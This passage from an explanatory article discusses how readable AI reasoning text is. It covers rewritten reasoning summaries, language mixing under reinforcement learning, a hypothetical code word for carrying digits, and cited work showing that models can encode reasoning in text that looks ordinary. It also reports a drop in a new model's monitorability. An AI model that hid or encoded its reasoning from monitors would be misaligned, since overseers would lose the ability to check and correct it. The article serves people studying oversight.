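If a passage in the "rewritten summary" of the reasoning behind the unit distance proof sounds like a mathematician thinking, the reader can't tell whether the model or the people who rewrote it made it sound that way.

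Publishing the raw text would remove this problem, but the text might be hard to read. Rewards for correct answers don't require ordinary English, and one result is that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Suppose a model came to write "gravel" whenever it carried a digit. The word would be a reliable sign of what the model was doing, and someone who had studied enough examples could learn to read it. Other readers would be puzzled, or misled if the word happened to make sense in the sentence. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader, which would be harder to notice than a strange word.

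What developers reward largely determines whether they can keep the reasoning text informative. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful reasoning text. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Gizmodo quotes the safety document as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.
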